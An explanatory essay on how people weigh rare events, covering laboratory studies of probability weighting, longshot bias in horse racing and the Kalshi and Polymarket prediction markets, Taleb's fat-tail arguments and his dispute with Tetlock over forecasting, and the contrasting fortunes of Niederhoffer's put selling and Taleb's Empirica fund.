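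The gap can reverse. In one experiment in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025), people who drew more than 16 times from each option overweighted rare events more than people who read the odds. In a second experiment, with fewer draws, the two groups did not differ. In a third, with an average of 11 draws, the usual gap appeared, and people who sampled gave rare events less weight. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in ten draws 35% of the time, and in sixteen draws 19% of the time. Most of the problems set one risky option against another, which tends to produce a small gap, but Tiede and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of draws in the data that Wulff and colleagues had pooled.

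People also chose between an option with stated odds and one they had sampled, and they weighed the two in the same way. An investor deciding whether to buy a put is in a similar position, having held the shares for years but only read about the option.

*The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025) reports another experiment, which varied whether people could learn the full range of outcomes. When they could, they preferred options with a small chance of a large gain to options with a small chance of a large loss. When they could not, this preference disappeared or reversed.

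Psychologists still commonly summarise the field by saying that people overweight rare events they read about and underweight those they learn about from experience, as *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) does. The newer experiments suggest, more narrowly, that people neglect rare events that are missing or scarce in their experience and tend to overweight those they know about. For example, if a crash comes in one year out of twenty on average, about 60% of ten-year investing periods contain no crash.

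### Wrong beliefs and heavy weights

Barberis divides a decision about a tail event into two steps. People first judge how likely the event is, then decide how much weight to give that probability. In his example, the true probability is 0.001, but a person judges it to be 0.002 and then gives it an even higher weight. The two errors can also work in opposite directions, as when someone thinks a crash is much less likely than it is but gives that estimate too much weight.

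People often overestimate rare dangers, and surveys have found that they exaggerate how often unusual causes of death occur. Before 2008, however, most people seem to have thought a severe financial crisis highly improbable. Barberis attributes both errors to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Plane crashes are easy to recall because they get heavy news coverage, but in 2005 few people could recall a time when similar economic conditions had quickly led to a crisis. If an event seems improbable enough, people may ignore it altogether when making a decision.

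Overestimating a probability is a mistake that better information can correct. Giving a known probability a high weight may instead be a taste, like the wish for a chance of becoming rich, and someone with that taste will keep overpaying after reading the statistics.

People's choices alone rarely show whether they overestimate a small probability or know it and give it extra weight. Many people choose home or car insurance with a low deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. Suppose a homeowner pays an extra $100 a year to reduce the deductible from $1,000 to $500, and makes a claim once in twenty years. The lower deductible saves an average of $25 a year. The homeowner may be overestimating how often claims happen or giving the known odds extra weight.

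Barberis cites indirect evidence that the weights people give to probabilities matter. Alok Kumar, Jeremy Page and Oliver Spalt found a stronger preference for lottery-like investments in Catholic regions of the United States than in Protestant ones. Protestant churches have disapproved of gambling more than the Catholic Church has. Religion could well affect whether people act on a taste for long odds, but it is harder to see why it would change their estimate of the odds.

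Flood insurance seems to contradict the evidence on deductibles. Many American homeowners in areas at risk of flooding go without cover, even though the federal government has long sold it at subsidised prices. Sales rise after a flood and then fall back over the following years. People who knew the odds and gave them extra weight would buy cheap cover and keep it. The rise and fall look more like changes in how likely people think a flood is, which seems higher just after a flood and lower as the memory fades. Some homeowners may also go without cover because they expect disaster aid to pay for repairs, or don't know that ordinary home insurance usually excludes floods.

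When Howard Kunreuther and Mark Pauly gave people an imaginary choice about insuring against natural disasters, most decided to buy cover after seeing a loss, according to Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki's *Tail events, emotions and risk taking* (2020).

The same household can therefore insure too much against a small loss and too little against a ruinous one. Insurers ask every customer to choose a deductible, which brings a possible claim to mind, but a household can go through a dry decade without having to think about floods.

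### Prices after calm years and after crashes

A put option is more like a deductible than flood cover, because its terms describe the rare event. Barberis points out that investors can see how lopsided the payoffs of an out-of-the-money put are without having experienced a crash. He lists the apparent overpricing of these options among the facts that probability weighting could explain. It may also explain why bettors tend to overpay for longshots.

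The 1992 theory can be applied to the put that costs $2,000 and pays $73,000 if the index falls 30%. If that crash comes in one quarter out of eighty, or once in twenty years, the put pays back about $912 on average. The theory gives a 1.25% chance of a loss a weight of 4.6%. In the theory, the pain of a loss also grows a little less than in proportion to its size. Together, these effects imply that a shareholder who knew the odds would pay up to about $2,200 for the put, more than twice its average payout.

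This price would be a bargain only if the shareholder badly underestimated the chance of a crash. The most the shareholder would pay falls to $912 only if they believe that a crash comes once in 64 years instead of once in 20. These figures come from a curve fitted to a small group of students choosing between modest sums, and Taleb objects that laboratory gambles have a known maximum payout and don't resemble markets well. But the figures show that people can underestimate the chance of a crash, as Taleb says they do, and still overpay for insurance against it.

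How far people misjudge the chance of a crash probably changes over time. After a long calm, more investors and traders have never lost money in a crash, so they should think one less likely and sell crash insurance for less. Sellers who also prefer frequent small gains will charge even less. Soon after a crash, people can easily recall one, so insurance should become expensive. If so, the best time to buy it is when hardly anybody wants it, although the price may be too high even then.

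Corgnet and colleagues tested how people react to a rare loss, using an asset that behaves much like a short position in crash insurance. In each of 300 rounds, people bid for the asset, which had a 0.66% chance of losing €10 and otherwise paid between 10 and 50 cents, so it was worth about 23 cents a round on average. Participants staked money they had earned by answering a survey on an earlier day, and two of the large losses would typically bankrupt them. A participant drew coloured tokens from a bag in another room to show that the draws were honest.

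People who saw the loss happen without owning the asset tended to lower their bids. In a market, that would mean demanding a higher premium to sell crash insurance. People who owned the asset and lost money tended to raise their bids, as if trying to win the money back, especially if earlier tests had shown they were strongly loss-averse. Sellers who behaved this way in a market would hold premiums down after a crash. But the experimenters lent every participant €10 so that they could keep bidding after a loss, whereas option sellers who have lost most of their capital usually have to stop. The onlookers' caution therefore probably matters more in markets.

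After a rare event, people's fear of another may dip before it rises, rather than jumping at once and slowly declining. In experiments with repeated choices, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) found that sensitivity to a rare event fell just after it happened, reached its lowest point about three rounds later, and peaked 12 to 15 rounds after the event before fading, according to the summary in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025). Laboratory rounds last seconds, and nobody knows how many months or years of trading they correspond to.

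A high price for a bet on a market fall is not necessarily a mistake after a crash. Large market moves tend to come in clusters, so another big fall is more likely in the following weeks and less likely in a calm spell. Psychological theories predict that prices overreact to these changes in risk.

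## Longshots at the racetrack, in prediction markets and in forecasting tournaments

Market crashes are so rare that it takes decades of option prices to tell whether buyers overpay. But thousands of bets on horse races, elections and inflation reports have been settled, and these bets usually pay a fixed sum or nothing, so anyone with the records can calculate the average return from backing unlikely outcomes. That return has been poor. Economists call the tendency of bets on unlikely outcomes to return less per dollar than bets on favourites longshot bias.

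### Horse races

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used the official records of all 6.4 million starts by racehorses in the United States from 1992 to 2001. American tracks pool the bets on a race, keep a share and divide the rest among the people who backed the winner, so the average bettor loses money, but how much depends on the odds. Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%.

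The pattern looks much the same in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds, and in Australia, where bookmakers compete with a state-run pool. Studies have found it since 1949, with a few exceptions in Hong Kong and Japan. Even bets on the strongest favourites lost a little on average, so no simple rule for picking horses by their odds made money.

Bettors may lose more on longshots because they know the chances and enjoy the risk, or because they treat a tiny chance as if it were a larger one. Data on bets to win can't show which explanation is right, because either can fit any pattern of returns if we assume the right taste for risk or the right misjudgment of the chances. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore looked at more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor has to name the first two horses in order.

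Take a horse at 4 to 1 and another at 9 to 1. If bettors misjudge chances but don't care about risk, these odds mean that they treat the first horse as having one chance in five of winning and the second as having one in ten. If the first horse wins, the second competes with the rest of the field for second place, and its chance of getting it is 1/10 divided by the remaining 4/5, or one in eight. The exacta then has a perceived chance of

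1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40

which corresponds to odds of 39 to 1. With the horses in reverse order, the chance is 1/10 × 2/9, or 1/45, and the odds are 44 to 1. The average odds in the records were 39 to 1 and 44 to 1. Bettors who loved risk would have accepted shorter odds on both exactas, since they accept poor returns on single horses at about 40 to 1.

The misperception model came closer to the actual price for 58% of 197,551 exactas and 71% of 137,756 trifectas, in which the bettor names the first three horses in order. The model works only if bettors judge each leg of the bet separately, as they do in the example. If they misjudged the chance of the whole combination instead, prices would be the same as if they loved risk.

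Bettors, like buyers of low-deductible insurance, may also know the chances and give small ones extra weight, in which case "misperception" is the wrong word. Either way, the distortion is milder at the track than in the laboratory. On the curve that fits the racing data, a 1% chance is weighted as about 1.6%, compared with the 5.5% that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains.

### Kalshi

Prediction markets offer similar bets on elections, economic data and Oscar winners. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents implies a 5% chance. Somebody else pays 95 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen.

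*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026; first circulated in 2025) covers 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, the first prediction market with a US federal licence, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. The data include the last price before each market closed and earlier prices at daily intervals, up to ten days back. Counting both sides of each trade, there are about 314,000 prices.

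People who bought at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money, after fees. The losses shrank as the price rose. Contracts above 50 cents earned small gains, which were statistically significant above 70 cents. A small pricing error can produce this pattern. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. The people on the other side pay 95 cents, win 97% of the time and earn about 2%.

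Bürgi and colleagues found the bias in both lightly and heavily traded markets. It was weaker in politics and entertainment than elsewhere, and it showed signs of fading in 2025. An earlier study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic prediction market with limits on stakes, found no such bias.

They also built a model of the exchange to see what could produce these returns. Disagreement among traders could not explain them by itself, because if beliefs had varied but been right on average, people who posted offers and waited would have made their largest profits on the cheapest contracts. They lost money on those contracts. The model fitted well when the average belief lay about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. The average trader would then put an event with a 1% chance at 5.4%, almost the same as the laboratory figure. The match may be an accident, because the model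 assumes that average belief rises in a straight line with the true probability, and it has to fit expensive contracts as well as cheap ones.

### Polymarket

The largest study so far has a less clear-cut result. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026, and calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until the event was decided.

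The answer depends on whether the average across purchases gives equal weight to every dollar, every contract or every event. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event. The 2024 presidential election, for example, was one event with a separate contract for each candidate.

| Equal weight for | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| every dollar | −19.3% | +0.8% |
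| every contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| every event | +4.1% | +0.4% |

The 19.3% loss is the best measure of what happened to the money people spent on longshots, but a few large wins or losses can move the total, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The average longshot cost about 1.2 cents and paid back about 1 cent. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts, which pulls down the average per contract, and much worse in the events that attracted the most money. A bettor who had put the same small sum on the longshots in every event would have come out slightly ahead.

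The bias also varies by subject. Longshots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency whether the average was weighted by dollars or by contracts. Sports showed no sign of the bias, which is surprising given its long history at the racetrack. In finance, the category closest to a bet on a crash, longshots lost 72% of the money spent on them, but when every contract was weighted equally, the loss was under 3% and could be due to chance. The heavy losses were therefore concentrated in the contracts that drew the most money.

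*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports the same general pattern over a wider range of prices, with losses on contracts at 30 cents or less and gains on those at 40 cents or more.

### Who profits from the longshots

On both exchanges, a trader can post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, or accept an existing offer. Kalshi calls the first trader the maker and the second the taker. On Kalshi, makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%, according to Bürgi and colleagues. On Polymarket, with every contract weighted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price for a longshot lost 31%, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. Much of the loss on a longshot therefore comes from paying the asking price, because a one-cent difference is large on a 3-cent contract.

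Kalshi makers who paid 50 cents or more, and so mostly bet against unlikely events, earned an average of 2.6% per contract. Since the contracts last days or weeks, that could add up to a high annual return, but the standard deviation of returns was 33%. A trader who buys at 95 cents gains 5 cents or loses 95, so one loss wipes out 19 wins. At that average and standard deviation, a trader would need about 640 unrelated bets of equal size to cut the chance of an overall loss to roughly 2%. Several bets on the same election or inflation figure would not count as unrelated.

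There is also little room for large investors. The median contract had about $9,000 staked on it by the time it closed, and the busiest tenth of contracts averaged only about $526,000. Anyone trying to invest millions would have to offer longshot buyers better prices and would earn less. Kalshi has also charged fees to makers since the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied.

Consistently buying favourites has not earned unusual profits on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the accounts with the strongest habit of buying favourites, and in the following month these accounts earned 0.25% on their favourites, compared with 0.88% for everyone else. Accounts with a habit of buying longshots lost about as much per dollar as other longshot buyers. Even so, 0.1% of Polymarket accounts took 67% of the profits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited in the Roosevelt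 Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*. Those accounts may have had better information or faster software, and the figure doesn't separate their longshot profits from the rest.

Anyone who sells longshots can lose to better-informed traders. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. A relative mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and fraternity members bet that he would not go. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30. Market makers who had taken the other side of those bets lost money when Bezos did not attend.

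Bartlett and O'Hara analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades. In markets about a single person or company, where inside knowledge matters most, makers won 63.4% of their contracts. They gained an average of 16.3 cents on each winning contract and lost an average of 23.1 cents on each losing one, for an average profit of 1.9 cents a contract. In markets on broad subjects such as share indices and inflation, they made 0.8 cents a contract. Makers typically hold their contracts until the event is decided, so they can lose their whole stake to a trader with inside knowledge.

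They could afford these losses because other customers overpaid for "yes" in single-name markets. "Yes" was overpriced at every price level, including the middle of the range, where neither side is a longshot. Some of the apparent preference for long odds may therefore be a preference for betting that something will happen.

### What a binary bet leaves out

The seller of a longshot contract on Kalshi knows the most they can lose. In a 2020 paper, Taleb argues that this makes such bets a poor guide to crashes, wars and epidemics, which have no fixed size. He accepts that people overestimate small probabilities when an experimenter states the odds and there is a single payoff, but he objects to concluding from this that people overestimate the danger of rare events.

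Call the size of a loss X and pick a threshold K, such as $1 million of flood damage. A binary bet depends only on the probability that X exceeds K. The expected harm from losses beyond the threshold also depends on how far beyond it they go:

expected harm = ∫ x f(x) dx, from K to infinity

where f(x) is the probability density of a loss of size x. Somebody who pictures every flood as a $1 million flood will instead multiply the probability by the threshold, K × P(X > K). For a bell curve the two are nearly equal. At a threshold that losses exceed 1% of the time, the expected harm is about 14% higher than the shortcut suggests, and the gap shrinks further out.

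For fat tails the gap does not close. In a power law, the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a) when x is large, and a smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. Leaving out the constant of proportionality, the density is a·x^(−a−1). If a is greater than 1,

expected harm = ∫ x · a·x^(−a−1) dx = [a/(a − 1)] · K^(1−a)

The shortcut gives K · K^(−a) = K^(1−a), so the true expected harm is a/(a − 1) times the shortcut's result, however high the threshold.

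| Exponent a | Expected harm ÷ (probability × threshold) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1.15 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 |

At an exponent of 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite and the ratio does not exist.

Suppose that a flood causing more than $1 million of damage has a 1% chance of happening, but a homeowner thinks the chance is 3% and pictures a loss of $1 million. The homeowner's expected loss is then $30,000. If the exponent is 1.15, the true expected loss is $77,000, so the homeowner has overestimated the probability threefold but underestimated the expected loss by more than half. If the exponent is 3, the true expected loss is $15,000, so the homeowner has overestimated both.

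The argument therefore depends on the exponent, and for stock-market crashes the large ratios look too high. Economists commonly estimate an exponent of about 3 for stock returns. If that also held for larger quarterly falls, those of more than 20% would average about 30%. An exponent of 1.15 would make them average more than 150%, which is impossible for an index. With an exponent of 3, the correction for size would be about 1.5, much less than the distortion that experimenters have found for stated odds of 1%. Taleb replies that nobody knows the exponent exactly, and that this uncertainty raises the average ratio. If the exponent could equally well be 2 or 4, the ratio would be 2 or 1.33, an average of 1.67 rather than 1.5.

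Taleb shows that people could overestimate probabilities and underestimate harm, but he offers no experiment showing that they do. He suggests that when people are asked how often floods or botulism kill, they may include severity in their answers. If so, some of the errors psychologists have recorded are sensible allowances for it. That seems plausible for vague questions about deaths, but it cannot explain why people pay too much for a 5-cent contract that pays at most $1.

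Taleb also shows that a trader can forecast correctly and still be ruined. Suppose a seller of volatility earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the day's market move in standard deviations, and correctly predicts that the average move over a week will be less than 1. If the moves are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the seller makes 2. If they are 0 on six days and 5 on the seventh, the average is the same, 0.71, but the seller loses 18. He compares this to XIV, an exchange-traded note that gained value when markets were calm and collapsed in February 2018.

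### The quarrel over forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades testing how well people forecast political events. In tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, his team identified and trained unusually accurate volunteers, known as superforecasters. In 2013 he and Taleb wrote a paper on the difference between predicting events and being exposed to them. Tetlock has since said the paper recognised their research programmes as complementary, while Taleb says it argued the opposite and that this was why he refused to take part in the IARPA project.

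The quarrel became public during the Covid pandemic, when Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, objected to forecasts that gave a single number of deaths. They put the tail exponent for pandemic deaths below 1, which means there is no finite average to forecast. (The world's population does limit the number of deaths, but the limit is so remote that they treat the losses as unbounded.) Even with an exponent of about 1.13, they noted, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate an average as reliably as 30 observations from a bell curve.

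Taleb and his co-authors agreed that the probability of passing a threshold can be forecast, and that the Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts, is a suitable way to judge such forecasts. But they considered these forecasts useless for managing risk and called superforecasting a "masquerade" when applied to tail events. They conceded that some warnings are frivolous, and called for precaution only against risks that can spread and multiply through a whole system.

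Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were not designed to measure tail risk. The organisers wanted to improve intelligence analysts' judgments, so they chose questions that would soon have an answer, about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (better) than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information.

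They expected the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events became rarer, and conceded that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could forecast tail risks well. They agreed that such risks would need other scoring methods and forecasts of a whole range of outcomes instead of a single probability.

But Tetlock and colleagues argued that Taleb needs probabilities too. A government can't prepare fully for every imaginable catastrophe, so it has to decide which are too improbable to act on. Better forecasters would make fewer mistakes in that choice. In an illustration based on the tournament results, superforecasters who flagged half of the events that happened would also flag 16% of those that didn't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues also asked what a prudent president would have done in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated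 chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that skill at estimating probabilities provides no information about expected harm when tails are fat. Small errors in a probability can correspond to large errors in the size of the event. In a power law with exponent a, halving the probability of exceeding a threshold multiplies that threshold by 2^(1/a), which is 1.26 when a is 3 but 4 when a is 0.5. They doubted that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. They accepted that probability forecasts make sense for elections and sports, and asked why superforecasters did not bet on those.

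The reply overstates the separation. It writes the expected harm above a threshold as

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, from K to infinity

Everything in this formula apart from K is the probability of exceeding some threshold, so somebody who could forecast those probabilities at every level would know the expected harm. Taleb's 2020 paper makes the related point that reproducing an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of binary bets. In practice, much of the harm may come from the most extreme thresholds, where there is little evidence to test anyone's forecasts. A good probability for one threshold is not enough, as Tetlock accepts in proposing to ask for the whole distribution.

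Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his tail-hedging strategies. Taleb and his co-authors replied that judging a mathematical claim by a single trading record is unscientific, and that qualified investors could already see the audited returns. They then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich. By the same reasoning, a forecaster's wealth cannot settle the argument either.

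### What a Brier score can show

A Brier score is the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and results, where a result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Forecasters like the score partly because nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe.

A good score on enough questions shows skill at judging the kinds of probabilities tested. That skill can be worth money in a prediction market, where longshot buyers lose heavily because they misjudge probabilities. But the same error barely changes a forecaster's score. Forecasting 5% for events that happen 3% of the time adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, to the average score, while paying 5 cents for those contracts loses 40% of the money on average.

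The score is even less informative about events as rare as crashes. Suppose two people forecast 100 unrelated events, each with a 1% chance. One always says 1% and the other always says 0%. Their expected scores are 0.0099 and 0.0100. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the person who said 0% gets a perfect score and beats the one who was right. It would take about 1,600 such questions for the expected difference between their scores to be twice its standard error. The difference between the forecasts still matters for betting, because someone who believed the 0% forecast would sell insurance against the event at any price above zero.

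Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for rare events, which penalises forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who said 0% would still be ahead of anyone who gave a higher probability until one of the events occurred, and would then receive an infinite penalty.

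## Niederhoffer the seller and Taleb the buyer

A trader who sells crash insurance looks best until a crash happens, just as a forecaster who always gives a rare event a 0% chance looks best until it occurs. Victor Niederhoffer, an American speculator, was selling out-of-the-money puts on the S&P 500 in 1997 when losses on a single day in October wiped out his fund. Two years later, Taleb and Mark Spitznagel began buying such options through a new firm, Empirica Capital, which had one excellent year and several poor ones before closing in 2004.

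For a time the two men traded with each other. Malcolm Gladwell's *Blowing Up* (2002), a *New Yorker* profile of them, reports that Niederhoffer had gone back to selling options by then and that Taleb was usually the buyer. When one of them made money on a given day, it had probably come from the other.

### October 1997

Niederhoffer had a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago, had won the US Open squash title, and believed in testing every trading idea on past data. Taleb visited him in 1996 and admired him, but wondered how much of his success was luck. In a passage from *Fooled by Randomness*, reprinted in FutureBlind's *The Blow-Up Artist*, Taleb writes that Niederhoffer relied on the statement "The market has never done this before". He sold puts, which earned a small income as long as that remained true. The puts were "naked", meaning that he held nothing that would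 gain if the market fell. About a month before his fund collapsed, he described the trade to Taleb over dinner, and Taleb went home depressed.

Gladwell writes that Niederhoffer ran through $130 million and lost his fund in a day, but other accounts spread the losses over three months. *The iconoclast of Brooklyn*, an interview in the magazine *Risk*, says that he lost nearly half of a $130 million fund in August 1997 by betting on Thailand's currency. Euromoney's *A speculator's latest lesson* attributes a loss of almost 50% to Thai shares and says that the October fall then took his remaining $70 million. The figures are consistent if the fund held $130 million before August. In that case, the puts lost the last $70 million after a different bet had already lost almost as much.

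On October 27 the Dow Jones index fell about 550 points, or 7%, and the exchange's emergency rules closed the stock market early for the first time. Niederhoffer (2005), in *Calling it a Day*, describes what followed. Nobody could be sure what his options were worth, because their value depended on which exchange or clearing house priced them and when. His broker, Refco, had to satisfy its own regulators and wanted control of the positions. He wanted to close them himself and was confident that his assets would cover the losses if he could do so in an orderly way. Instead he handed all the assets and debts to Refco and agreed to pay it another $2 million of his own money.

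Niederhoffer wrote this to defend himself after Refco collapsed in 2005 and newspapers traced part of its hidden debts to him, so he had reason to make his position look sound. But Taleb, who had no such reason, supports him on one point, writing in his 2013 letter that the options that bankrupted the fund expired worthless a few weeks later.

### How a seller goes broke on worthless options

Suppose a seller with $10 million sells 3,000 puts with a strike of 900 and a month to run when the index stands at 1,000. At an implied volatility of 20%, the standard pricing formula, Black–Scholes, values each put at $73, so the seller collects about $220,000, or 2.2% of capital. The next day the index falls 7%, to 930, and frightened traders push implied volatility up to 40%.

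| | Price of one put | Cost of buying back all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $73 | $0.2 million |
| Index falls 7%, volatility unchanged | $938 | $2.8 million |
| Volatility doubles, index unchanged | $1,075 | $3.2 million |
| Both | $2,881 | $8.6 million |

The index is still 30 points above the strike, and if it stays there the puts will pay nothing. But the clearing house, which guarantees the trades, revalues them every day at current prices. After subtracting the cost of buying back the puts, the seller now has $1.6 million left. A small further drop in the index would also cost the seller about as much as it would cost somebody who owned $102 million of shares, up from $10 million before the fall.

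The broker has to pay the clearing house if the customer can't, so it demands a much larger deposit within hours. When the money doesn't arrive, it buys the puts back. Other sellers' brokers and everybody who wants insurance are also buying puts, and the few traders willing to sell ask a high price. At $3,500 a put, buying them back costs $10.5 million, so the seller loses everything and owes the broker about $280,000. If the market then recovers, as it did on October 28, 1997, when the S&P 500 rose about 5%, the gain goes to whoever holds the short position by then, not the original seller.

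A seller with $20 million and the same 3,000 puts would probably have met the deposit, waited out the month and kept the $220,000. After his Thai losses, Niederhoffer no longer had that kind of reserve.

Taleb's letter gives the general pattern, listing how many times over an option's price rises when implied volatility goes up and the market doesn't move. Taleb doesn't specify the period over which he measures standard deviations, but his figures match those for a one-month option if the standard deviations are daily. At an implied volatility of 16%, one daily standard deviation is about 1%, so a strike ten standard deviations below the index is only about 10% below it.

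| Distance of strike, in standard deviations | Volatility doubles | Volatility triples | Volatility quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 27 | 79 | 143 |
| 15 | 302 | 1,486 | 3,298 |
| 20 | 7,686 | 72,741 | 208,429 |

The options that rise by the largest multiples cost almost nothing to begin with. These rises hurt sellers because earning a worthwhile income from such cheap options means selling an enormous number of them. Taleb counted at least six occasions in 25 years when implied volatility quadrupled.

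He also wrote that changes in implied volatility, not the market's movement, ruined Niederhoffer. That seems too strong. In the example, the market's fall and the jump in volatility do similar damage separately, and the seller survives either one but not both. Buyers gain from the same two changes. *October Pain Was 'Black Swan' Gain* (Patterson, 2008) reports that in late September 2008 Universa paid 90 cents each for S&P 500 puts with a strike of 850. By October 10 the puts cost $60, although the index closed that day at 899, still above the strike. Universa sold most of them for a little less than $60.

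Daily demands for cash can ruin a seller whose bet would eventually have made money, but trading without them can be worse. Lleo and Ziemba note in *How to lose money in derivatives* that large institutions often trade with each other without these demands, so losses can build up unnoticed. They also cite Nick Leeson, who broke Barings Bank in 1995 by selling puts and calls on Japan's Nikkei index before the Kobe earthquake.

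### Empirica's daily losses

Taleb decided never to use a strategy that could blow up. Empirica bought out-of-the-money puts and calls on hundreds of stocks, replaced them as they expired, and kept the rest of its money in Treasury bills. *Taleb Outsells Greenspan as Black Swan Gives Worst Turbulence* (Baker-Said, 2008), a Bloomberg profile, reports that the firm downloaded 600,000 option prices every night and bid for large blocks to get them cheaply. Since Taleb and Spitznagel knew in advance how much they would spend, they could guarantee that investors would lose no more than 13% in a year.

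Gladwell spent a day in Taleb's office in spring 2002. "We cannot blow up, we can only bleed to death," Taleb told him. By 11:30 a.m. the fund had recovered 28% of the money it had spent on options that day, and an hour later 40%, which left it down by several hundred thousand dollars. On the four previous days it had recovered between 48% and 85%. It had lost money for a year, apart from a few days such as those just after the market reopened following the September 11 attacks.

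The founders expected to be tempted to stop, so they wrote a protocol for every situation, including how to change the protocol itself. Taleb called Spitznagel his "cop". Taleb still looked too often at the running loss, and when things were going well he kept parking in the same space.

### What Empirica earned

No audited record is public. Taleb gave Baker-Said rough figures for most years. *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* (Tavakoli 2009), an article by a consultant critical of Taleb, repeats the *Wall Street Journal*'s figures for the main fund, Empirica Kurtosis. More precise numbers come from a statement that somebody put online. In December 2010 and January 2011, editors argued on Wikipedia's *Talk:Empirica Capital* page about whether to use the statement, and they never established who had issued it.

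| Year | Taleb and the press | Unverified statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about +60% | +56.9% |
| 2001 | a loss | −8.4% |
| 2002 | about −12% | −13.2% |
| 2003 | small gain | −3.9% (January and February only) |
| 2004 | small gain | none |

The two sets roughly agree, and the loss of 3.9% in early 2003 is consistent with a small gain for the full year. If the statement is right, an investor who joined at the start of 2000 was up 20% after 38 months, or 5.9% a year. Over those months, Treasury bills earned about 12% and the S&P 500 lost about 40% including dividends. An investor who joined at the start of 2002, as nervous investors were doing after September 11, had lost 17% by the end of February 2003.

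The fund did worst in the middle of a long fall in share prices. Over 2001 and 2002 together, the S&P 500 lost 31% and Empirica, on the unverified figures, lost 20%. Tavakoli asks how a fund built for rare shocks could lose money in the year of the September 11 attacks. Part of the answer is that, by Baker-Said's account, the market then drifted down slowly while volatility dropped, and options far from the current price need a sudden move to pay off. Tavakoli suggests another possibility, that frightened clients push a fund to buy more insurance just when it is most expensive, but she has no evidence that this happened at Empirica.

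Taleb says that Empirica was meant to protect investors and never to make money, so it is fair to judge it by its effect on a portfolio. By that measure, it did little better than cash. On the unverified figures, a portfolio with 80% in the S&P 500 and 20% in the fund, rebalanced every January, would have lost about 29% over the 38 months, compared with about 31% if the 20% had been in Treasury bills.

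Empirica's small gains in 2003 and 2004 do not show how much buying tail options earned, because by then it was also selling options with strikes near the current price for some clients.

Taleb told Baker-Said that he closed Empirica because he wanted to write and feared a return of the throat cancer he had survived in the 1990s. Patterson blames several years of lacklustre returns, and both explanations could be true. The firm returned about $380 million to investors. Taleb's website later carried the statement that Empirica "was never closed". Tavakoli thought this misleading, since the trustee in Bermuda confirmed to her that the Kurtosis fund was wound up in 2004 and 2005.

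### Why selling is more comfortable than buying

In "Bleed or Blowup?", published in the *Journal of Behavioral Finance* the year he closed Empirica, Taleb argues that people and institutions prefer steady small gains with a rare disaster to steady small losses with a rare windfall, even when the second is the better bet. He finds the same preference in banking, where a lender collects a little interest from most borrowers and occasionally loses the whole loan.

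One reason is that feelings do not grow in proportion to money. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a gain of x dollars feels like x raised to the power 0.88, and that a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size pleases. Suppose that a buyer loses $1 a day for 99 days and wins $99 on the hundredth. The seller has the opposite results, and both end level. If each day is felt separately, then

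buyer: 99^0.88 − 2.25 × 99 = 57 − 223 = −166

seller: 99 − 2.25 × 99^0.88 = 99 − 128 = −29

The buyer has had a much more miserable hundred days than the seller for the same money. Gladwell similarly explains why investors like small daily winnings, citing an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people gambled to avoid a loss but took a sure gain.

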